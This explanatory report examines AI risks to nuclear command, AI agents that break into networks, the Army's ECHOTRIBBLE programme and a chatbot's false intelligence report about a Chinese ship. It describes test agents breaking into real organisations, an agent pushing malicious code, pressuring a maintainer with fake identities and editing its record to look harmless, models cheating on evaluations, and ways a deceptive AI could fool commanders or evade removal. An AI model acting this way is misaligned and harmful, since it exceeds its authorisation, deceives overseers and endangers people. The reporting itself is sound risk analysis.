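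Newer weapons make even accurate warnings harder to interpret. A hypersonic glide vehicle can change course after separating from its rocket, so warning teams probably could not predict its target. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and warning teams can't determine which from sensor data. Software could estimate the target or the warhead type, but a president might mistake the estimate for a measurement.

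Correcting a false alarm can also take too long. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and warned residents that a ballistic missile was coming. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, almost four times as long as a president would have to decide. This is weak evidence about nuclear command, since the alert did not fool the military, which had detected no missile. Knight-Boyle worries that in a crisis people might have suspected a cyber attack on the warning system rather than a mistake.

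### Severed links

American crews launch only when they receive an order, so cutting their communications would normally prevent a launch. Cutting all of them would also be hard. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's command centre, an E-4B, a converted airliner, could replace it, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can pass orders to submarines and bombers and launch land-based missiles itself.

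The greater danger is that commanders who lost warning and communications satellites in a crisis might think a nuclear strike was starting, because an enemy planning one would have good reason to attack those satellites first. Pentagon officials have said that an attack on these systems would be highly escalatory, and they are particularly concerned about a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that Russia is developing. Some of the satellites also carry messages for conventional forces, so a country that disabled one to cut off an army's communications might not realise that it had also appeared to threaten the president's control of nuclear weapons.

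Land-based missiles make it harder for a president to wait, because an incoming strike might destroy them before they are launched. Nobody has admitted ordering the Starshield limits in Ukraine, and commanders facing a similar disruption to nuclear systems might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a software fault, an intruder or a war.

A defensive AI could cause the same confusion by mistakenly cutting the links to a missile squadron. General Stanton saw this danger for soldiers' radios.

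### Bad advice with no time to check it

A president with only ten minutes, compared with the Kabul strike cell's eight hours, would depend heavily on the advisers' summary and options. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), fears that AI will produce menus of responses that omit more creative options, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine's confident-sounding output over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

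Planners and lawyers prepare the strike options in the president's briefcase before a crisis. But Strategic Command can also design a new strike during a crisis if it involves only a few weapons, and has spent decades trying to do this faster. AI would be an obvious tool for this. Lawyers would still review the new plan, though more quickly than usual. They might catch an unlawful target, but they would be less likely to notice that the software had left out a better option or understated the case for waiting.

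AI could also move the decision to before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, reports that the military is increasingly building AI into systems for "left of launch" operations, which try to prevent an enemy from launching. These systems predict a launch or identify what the military could attack to stop one. An earlier prediction gives leaders more time but is harder to check, because a missile still in its silo has no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect and does not appear on warning radars. If leaders attacked because of a wrong prediction, they might start the war they were trying to prevent.

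AI might also reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, because better analysis could give a president more confidence that a warning was false, and faster staff work could leave more of the ten minutes for thought. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, asks whether such tools reduce the risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow. It also mentions that AI systems have used force more readily than people in simulated wars. The effect probably depends on the task, since a program that checks for a faulty sensor seems much safer than one that recommends a response.

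### Replacing the old equipment

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system along with its nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office expects the command system to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces puts the ten-year cost of operating and modernising the whole arsenal at $946 billion, about six times as much.

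| Job | In service now | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches from space | Infrared satellites, deployed from 2011 | New satellites in high and polar orbits, then many more in lower orbits |
| Carrying messages by satellite | Hardened satellites, launched from 2010 | Evolved Strategic SATCOM |
| Airborne command centre for the president | E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 from the 1970s | E-4C |
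| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B, a modified Boeing 707 from 1989 | E-130J, a modified transport aircraft |
| Launching land-based missiles from the air | E-6B | Not settled; the Air Force is planning "Looking Glass-Next" |

Having many satellites in lower orbits should make the warning system harder to destroy, but the new equipment may be easier to hack. Knight-Boyle writes that the old system was largely safe from cyber attack because it had no connection to the internet, and expects its exposure to grow as the military modernises it. Pentagon officials have also discussed closer integration with conventional command systems and want to use commercial technology. Both could introduce weaknesses like those test teams found in conventional weapons, although nuclear systems may well get more careful treatment.

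Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year, and a law for fiscal 2024 directed it to build defences around the actual threats. An earlier law ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems, partly to prevent cyber attacks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. The Congressional Research Service describes these requirements but gives no results from them. GAO's assessment in June 2025 suggested possible cost and schedule problems in some of the new command systems. Sentinel's lack of an approved cybersecurity strategy is still the clearest public warning sign.

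Keeping the old machines would not be a safe alternative. They wear out, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened on isolated computers. Staff could trace each of those errors to one chip or one set of test data, but tracing an error may be much harder in a system with more software and more connections.

AI has a smaller role in plans for nuclear command than the public debate might suggest. General Anthony Cotton, while he led Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. But Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that this work is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office tasks. The one nuclear use they name is protecting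 the command system against cyber attack. Their account is more convincing than Kimball's because it is more specific. However, intelligence software outside the nuclear system can still affect what a president hears in a crisis.

### Russia, Britain and China

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic retaliation than any other country is known to have. In the late Cold War it deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could strike back if an attack killed its leaders. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes the system as semi-automatic, with a small number of human operators still involved. Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the arsenal if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin.

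Perimeter could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, according to an analysis by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that Fakti.bg summarises in *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*. The operator could then refuse to launch, at least in principle. In either version, losing contact with the leadership moves the system closer to a launch, whereas in the United States it would normally prevent one. An intruder who cut the link would still have to produce signs of a nuclear attack, and officers would need to have already switched the system on.

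Schwartz and Horowitz also found evidence that a government could strengthen its threats by automating its nuclear weapons, or by claiming to have done so. They presented more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public with a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervenes. People controlled the threatened strike in one version, and an automated system controlled it in the other. The public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe the automated threat, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support backing down. The effect was moderate, and many participants did not change their position.

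Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and its nuclear command system supports no conventional operations. An attack on a British army brigade's computers is therefore unlikely to look like an attack on the deterrent. China has nuclear forces on land and at sea that Maas and colleagues describe as dual-use, so an opponent trying to disrupt conventional missiles could hit nuclear ones or their command links by mistake. In 2023, Maas and colleagues saw no sign that China's military AI programmes focused on automated nuclear launch.

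### Six pathways to escalation

The same chapter sets out six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. It describes them as hypothetical, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Pathway | How it could lead to war | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | A system authorises a launch or picks targets without supervision | No known case; Perimeter is a partial precedent |
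| People decide under more pressure | Faster warfare, or fear of an enemy's AI, leads to a rushed choice | The short decision time is well documented; AI's effect on it is not |
| AI runs systems near nuclear command | A fault in a power grid or intelligence system spreads | Militaries use AI in intelligence; no known nuclear consequence |
| AI distorts information | False reports make leaders misread a crisis | False alarms have happened, but without AI |
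| AI helps attack nuclear command | An intruder disrupts it, or a victim misreads the attack | AI agents can break into networks; no public case involves nuclear command |
| AI upsets the nuclear balance | A country thinks it can find and destroy an enemy's weapons, or fears losing its own | Mostly argument about future capabilities |

Automated decisions get the most attention, but the evidence for them is some of the weakest. When Maas and colleagues wrote, developers faced a technical obstacle as well as official opposition. They had too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a model well. That obstacle may shrink as AI improves.

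The cyber pathway has changed most since 2023. The chapter reported no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons, but AI agents can now break into real networks. Even a failed attack could be dangerous, because the victim might not know who launched it or why.

Kimball offers a possible example of the last pathway. He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He does not explain how large a role AI played, and Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The case is better evidence that countries will risk hitting such sites than that AI causes them to do so.

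Maas and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of escalation. One kind, "catalytic" escalation, is especially relevant to a capable AI. It occurs when a third party interferes with the command system of one of two rivals and sets off a war between them. Maas and colleagues do not consider future general-purpose AI, but a misaligned AI could be that third party. It could set off a war without launch codes if it deceived a leader for longer than the leader had to check the information.

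### Promises of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. The statement covers only the decision, so an AI could write the warning a president relied on without violating it.

American policy has been broader since at least 2022, when the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. Congress declared in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the need for "positive human actions" to carry it out. The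 section is a statement of policy and does not mention warning data.

In 2026, governments mostly repeated their earlier positions on human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists their statements. In May, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest leaders. India said in February that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan also supports human control.

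It is much less clear what the promise requires. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator has to select and authorise specific targets. This definition hardly covers the work of informing a president. An officer who reads out an AI's assessment without checking it is arguably in the loop, but adds no protection. Russia has objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

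As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) wants governments to specify how much human control each task requires and to set clear red lines. Kimball proposes a binding agreement and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. Other countries would find such firebreaks hard to verify because they would consist largely of secret software.

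Kimball also wants nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation. The Cold War argument for such planning was that the Soviet Union would be less likely to attack if the United States could respond before the missiles landed. Critics reply that the time pressure could cause an accidental launch. A president who was prepared to wait would be less likely to launch on a false warning, whether it came from a bad chip, an intruder or a faulty AI. Waiting makes sense mainly because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate, so the case for waiting would weaken if AI and underwater drones could find them.

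## AI agents that break into computer networks

An AI agent trying to disrupt nuclear command would first have to break into it. There is no public case of this, but agents have broken into other networks, simulated and real.

### Simulated break-ins

Some of the best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023 that often tests AI models before their release. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

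Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version succeeded in six of ten.

That version also solved Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower is the closest public test to breaking into a networked weapon, because industrial control systems run physical machinery.

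| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
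| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 scored two of ten on The Last Ones, and AISI later reported three. Each model had ten attempts, so small differences between scores mean little.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports more recent results on a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI planted no route into the network and gave it stronger defences, such as signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on each machine. The agents started without a password and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models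 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Working from only an objective, the agents formed ideas about how the hardened services worked, tested those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It matters more for weapons than the success rate does, because an attacker would find few published instructions for breaking into a weapon.

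The result has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff watched the network or responded to alarms. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human helper could improve it.

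Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

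AISI also measures how long a hacking task the best models can complete four times out of five, where length means the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

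These figures are approximate, because most of the human times are estimates and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are too easy to show its limit. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Attackers may not need the strongest model. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

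### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Axios reported that OpenAI afterwards paused part of its model training for two weeks.

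At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that agents also broke into Australian government computers.

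Help Net Security says the agents that breached Hugging Face and the Australian computers had no instruction to attack anything, which is a little misleading for Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, but CyberScoop points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents the agents were trying to solve a challenge. It is less surprising for an agent to go too far in a hacking test than to start hacking during an ordinary task, such as booking a hotel.

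AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

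In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several fake online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A maintainer caught and rejected the code. After someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

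The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. It is also tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. It admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

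A faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions also broke the rules. AISI cannot say for certain when the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real. The agents also fit the definition of misaligned AI only loosely, since they were pursuing the aim AISI had given them by means it had not intended, though the same behaviour would still worry a weapon's owner.

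A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install, which makes it especially relevant to weapons that rely on software updates. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

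People also use AI to attack networks. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. One attack that month disrupted online services at Britain's welfare ministry. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the investigation is unfinished and the government has not named the attackers. In IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC says recent attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new. AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

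### From an office network to a weapon

These results come mostly from ordinary company networks and public websites. A weapon can be harder to attack because its network is isolated, its hardware is rare, its protocols are secret or its defenders are monitoring it. More capable AI would weaken some of these protections more than others.

Discs and software updates usually cross air gaps, and a more capable AI would be better at tampering with them and at persuading people to carry them. If nothing crossed the gap, no agent could cross it, however skilled. Owners may weaken isolation more than the AI does, because they keep connecting machines for convenience, and armies are tempted to do the same. The NCSC finds that energy companies still have old systems that were never meant to go online, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

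Rare hardware is another obstacle. The agents on Zero Energy attacked Windows systems, and far more has been published about those than about a drone's flight computer. An agent would also have trouble getting a flight computer to practise on. An experiment on the real machine might crash it and alert the crew, as even simple scans did in some of the Pentagon's tests.

Better AI would need less written guidance, but it would still need something to experiment on, unless it could steal detailed designs. The protection that weapons get from being obscure should therefore weaken quickly for their ordinary parts and slowly for their unusual ones. Many weapons contain commercial software, and the computers that plan their missions may be ordinary too.

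A protocol is the set of rules machines use to format their messages. If a data link is safe only because outsiders don't know its protocol, AI will probably weaken that protection quickly, since an agent that can record enough traffic can try to work out the rules. The agents on Zero Energy analyzed protocols as part of their work. Strong encryption should last much longer. Being intelligent barely helps an agent guess a long random key, so it would have to steal the key or find a mistake in how the equipment uses it. The default passwords in GAO's 2018 audit suggest that mistakes happen.

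Active defenders are the hardest obstacle to judge because AISI's ranges had none, though AISI plans to add them. A real security team might spot an agent in its first hour and cut it off, or might miss it for weeks, as operators of American weapons missed the test teams that attacked their systems.

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single release. The Centre also says existing defences still slow AI-enabled attacks if organisations set them up properly.

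But defenders have to install a fix as well as find the flaw. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours, whereas a weapons programme can take months to test one update. Better AI may therefore favour those attacking weapons over those defending them for some years, even if it eventually makes browsers safer.

### Armies' defensive agents

The US Army is trying to automate more of its cyber defence. Through Project Griffin, it is developing agents that detect intruders and respond together with a human operator. An Army official told AFCEA that the agents might one day respond alone, but acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. Another tool, Dyadikos, uses machine learning to check program files for hidden threats, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*. Such a tool could catch an altered software update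 before it reached a weapon.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, has a team of about ten people building and training AI agents. The agents' jobs range from routine staff work to hunting for intruders on the Pentagon's network. Eubank said in AFCEA that every agent learns a role in the cyber force, "so there's no rogue things going on here". A defined role isn't very reassuring, because the agents in AISI's incident had one too.

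A defensive agent also needs enough granted access to cut connections, with the risk to friendly soldiers that General Stanton described.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

Eubank's command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents the Army had circulated to possible contractors. The Army wants agents that can navigate an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. According to Help Net Security, the documents define "neutralize" as disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system.

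The agents should be small and stealthy and work on cloud systems, on contested networks and behind air gaps. They must "operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what the agents attack and where, but the agents are meant to report back as little as possible and erase themselves afterwards, ideally before the victim notices. In one scenario shown to companies on 24 June 2026, an agent on a laptop finds other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself built for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer.

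If the Army gets what it asks for, ECHOTRIBBLE will be close to an autonomous weapon whose targets are computers. Like a drone without a radio link, an agent that seldom contacts its owners is harder to detect but also harder to call off if it starts attacking the wrong network.

The programme is at an early stage. On 16 July the Army asked companies for white papers on how they would build such a tool. A defence non-profit in Georgia, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, is developing it with two Army organisations. There is no public information on whether a working version exists or how an agent would tell a military computer from a civilian one. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

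That last gap matters because experts told Biddle that the agents might pass through a water company or a small business on the way to their target. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" and noted that AI systems have knowingly attacked targets they weren't supposed to. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he was likely to oppose the idea, but AISI's incident supports his point about past attacks. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would also have permission to attack from the start.

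The Pentagon also wants agents in other parts of its operations. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes a project called Agent Network, which will develop and test agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. An agent in that role would be given access to the decisions that direct weapons.

### Whether such agents are harder to stop than physical weapons

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous cyber agents are more dangerous than the armed robots that most critics of military AI worry about. A physical weapon that escapes its owners' control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so the damage is closer to an industrial accident than a catastrophe. A cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself. Once it has spread across many networks, seizing one machine achieves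 little, and defenders can never be sure they have found every copy.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack except the last, choosing how and when to do the damage. Zero Energy suggests that agents have since become much better at planning a whole intrusion, but it did not test that last stage because the agents only had to gain control.

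The paper is right that copies make an agent harder to remove, but it is less convincing about supplies. Its examples include WannaCry and NotPetya, worms that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, but each was only a few hundred kilobytes. A leading AI model is vastly larger and needs powerful chips, so it can't hide on just any office computer.

Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model across distant machines would make it slower and less stealthy, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. Until then, a highly capable agent depends on data centres, whose owners can switch it off. The copies in the ECHOTRIBBLE scenario would have the same difficulty. A copy small enough to run on an iPad would presumably be much less capable than the best models unless it contacted a larger one elsewhere, and the Army wants to minimise outside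 contact.

Computing power is still much easier to get than missiles. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's. An agent could also steal computing power, such as from idle clusters of AI chips. Defenders might not notice the model's files arriving. The paper lists several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network and nobody detected it in time.

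Dubber and Lazar argue that a network is easier to interpret than a battlefield because messages follow well-specified formats. This is their reply to the possible objection that an agent working alone would stall when something unexpected happened. The reply is fair for power companies and hospitals but weaker for military data links with secret protocols.

An agent can also be hard to delete without being able to do great harm. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. AISI's results are far short of that, since they concern small simulated networks without defenders. An agent that survived on a thousand office computers would still need a weapon, or something else that moves, to hurt anyone physically, though unlike a drone it could keep looking for one.

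States have reasons to build AI agents that break into computer networks. A small country that could not afford nuclear weapons might leave agents in a rival's power grid with instructions to strike if an attack killed its own leaders, much like the Soviet Perimeter system. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would prevent this, because a state could not disclose the flaws its agents exploit without making the agents useless.

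They have more confidence in separated networks, manual overrides and non-digital backups, and they want governments to keep their cyber weapons from leaking. Their example is the set of hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers took from the NSA and published, which criminals soon began using. ECHOTRIBBLE would carry a similar risk every time the Army used it. Unlike a missile, which is destroyed when it hits its target, an agent that failed to erase itself would leave the enemy a copy to study and perhaps use in return.

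## The false AI report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military nearly used force against a Chinese ship because an analyst asked a chatbot a question and other people believed its false answer. The chatbot had not broken into any computers, whereas an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have to get into an enemy's computers before it could do any harm.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. The United States was at war with Iran that spring, and an intelligence report circulating in the military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

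### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for American commando units. Intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest had originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.

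The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the military. The format apparently made it look like any other intelligence report (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

Commanders believed the report and began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of the next few hours. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were in the air. Officials did not look harder at the report until just before the operation, when they found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

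One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes a more measured claim, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, but a broader conflict only in the wrong circumstances. Those circumstances are not hard to imagine, though, since armed strangers would have been climbing aboard a ship in a war zone.

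### What CNN could not find out

The account rests entirely on CNN's unnamed sources, four of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Other outlets have retold the story without independently confirming it, and some got details wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the error, but CNN reported that an analyst made the error and officials discovered it. Four sources are unlikely to have invented the same episode, but people who worry about the military's use of AI might well exaggerate how close it came to disaster.

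CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have made up the nuclear components, which is what people usually mean by "hallucinated". Or it may have misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, such as an industrial part with both civilian and nuclear uses, which a human analyst could also have done.

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or a government system. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, but has no evidence either way. An analyst may have given secrets to a private company's software if the chatbot was commercial, and if it was a government system, official approval did not prevent the error. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal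 tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* also notes that there is no information on which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the forces preparing to board, and that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread the intelligence.

### The checks that failed and the one that worked

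The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error, by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials said that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster, and one person told CNN that AI lets people reach bad ideas faster.

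The report's format then hid the problem from its readers. Poor organisation can be a sign that a writer was rushed or unsure, but a language model can organise a report well in seconds, which removes that sign. Officials learned that the analyst had used AI only when they investigated, so the report probably had no clear label about how it was produced.

Commanders were the next check. They reasonably started preparing before anyone had confirmed the report, because the ship might otherwise have reached port and they could always cancel. But someone could have checked the evidence while the boarding team was getting ready, instead of when aircraft were already in the air.

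Officials caught the error by comparing the report with the underlying intelligence. Officers at NORAD did much the same in 1979 and 1980, when they looked at the original satellite and radar data instead of trusting the screens that combined it. The officials dealing with the ship still had access to the original data, and they had time to check it because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes a while to organise. An officer using NGC2, the Army's new command network, might have only seconds to make the same check.

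It is unclear whether this late check was routine or the result of one person's doubts. If it was routine, the safeguards worked, though only at the last moment; otherwise, the United States was lucky and should not count on being lucky again. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets.

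### How this differs from deliberate deception

An analyst asked the chatbot a question and it gave a wrong answer, as chatbots sometimes do. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying to cause a confrontation or that anyone had tampered with it. But a misaligned AI, or a foreign intelligence service that had altered a model, could try to cause a confrontation in the same way.

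The episode is good evidence that a false claim from an AI can be enough to get armed forces moving. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot did nothing to make that response more likely, but a deceptive AI could wait for a crisis, choose a claim commanders already feared was true, and express just enough doubt to sound careful.

The incident is much weaker evidence that a deception would succeed. Officials caught the error because the underlying intelligence did not support the report, and an AI trying to deceive them would have to plan for that check. It could alter the intelligence, but only if it had permission to change the databases or broke into them.

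It could also choose a claim that is hard to check. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, software executive Garrett Lee says AI can combine several data sets into an assessment that no single document contains. Lee was worried about secrecy, since harmless data can add up to a sensitive conclusion. Such conclusions are also hard to verify, because there is no original document to compare them with and a checker has to redo the reasoning.

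If people caught a model deceiving them, they would probably stop using it, so a careful deceiver would save its attempts for occasions that mattered. Innocent errors are likely to be far more common, but they aren't directed at any goal. Analysts could find it very difficult to tell the two apart afterwards. Because they expect chatbots to make mistakes, they might take a failed deception for another hallucination and keep using the model.

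Inspecting models before use would help, at least against tampering. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the government's review process for AI models exempts open ones, whose code users can customise. An executive briefed on the policy said this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

### The strategy of January 2026

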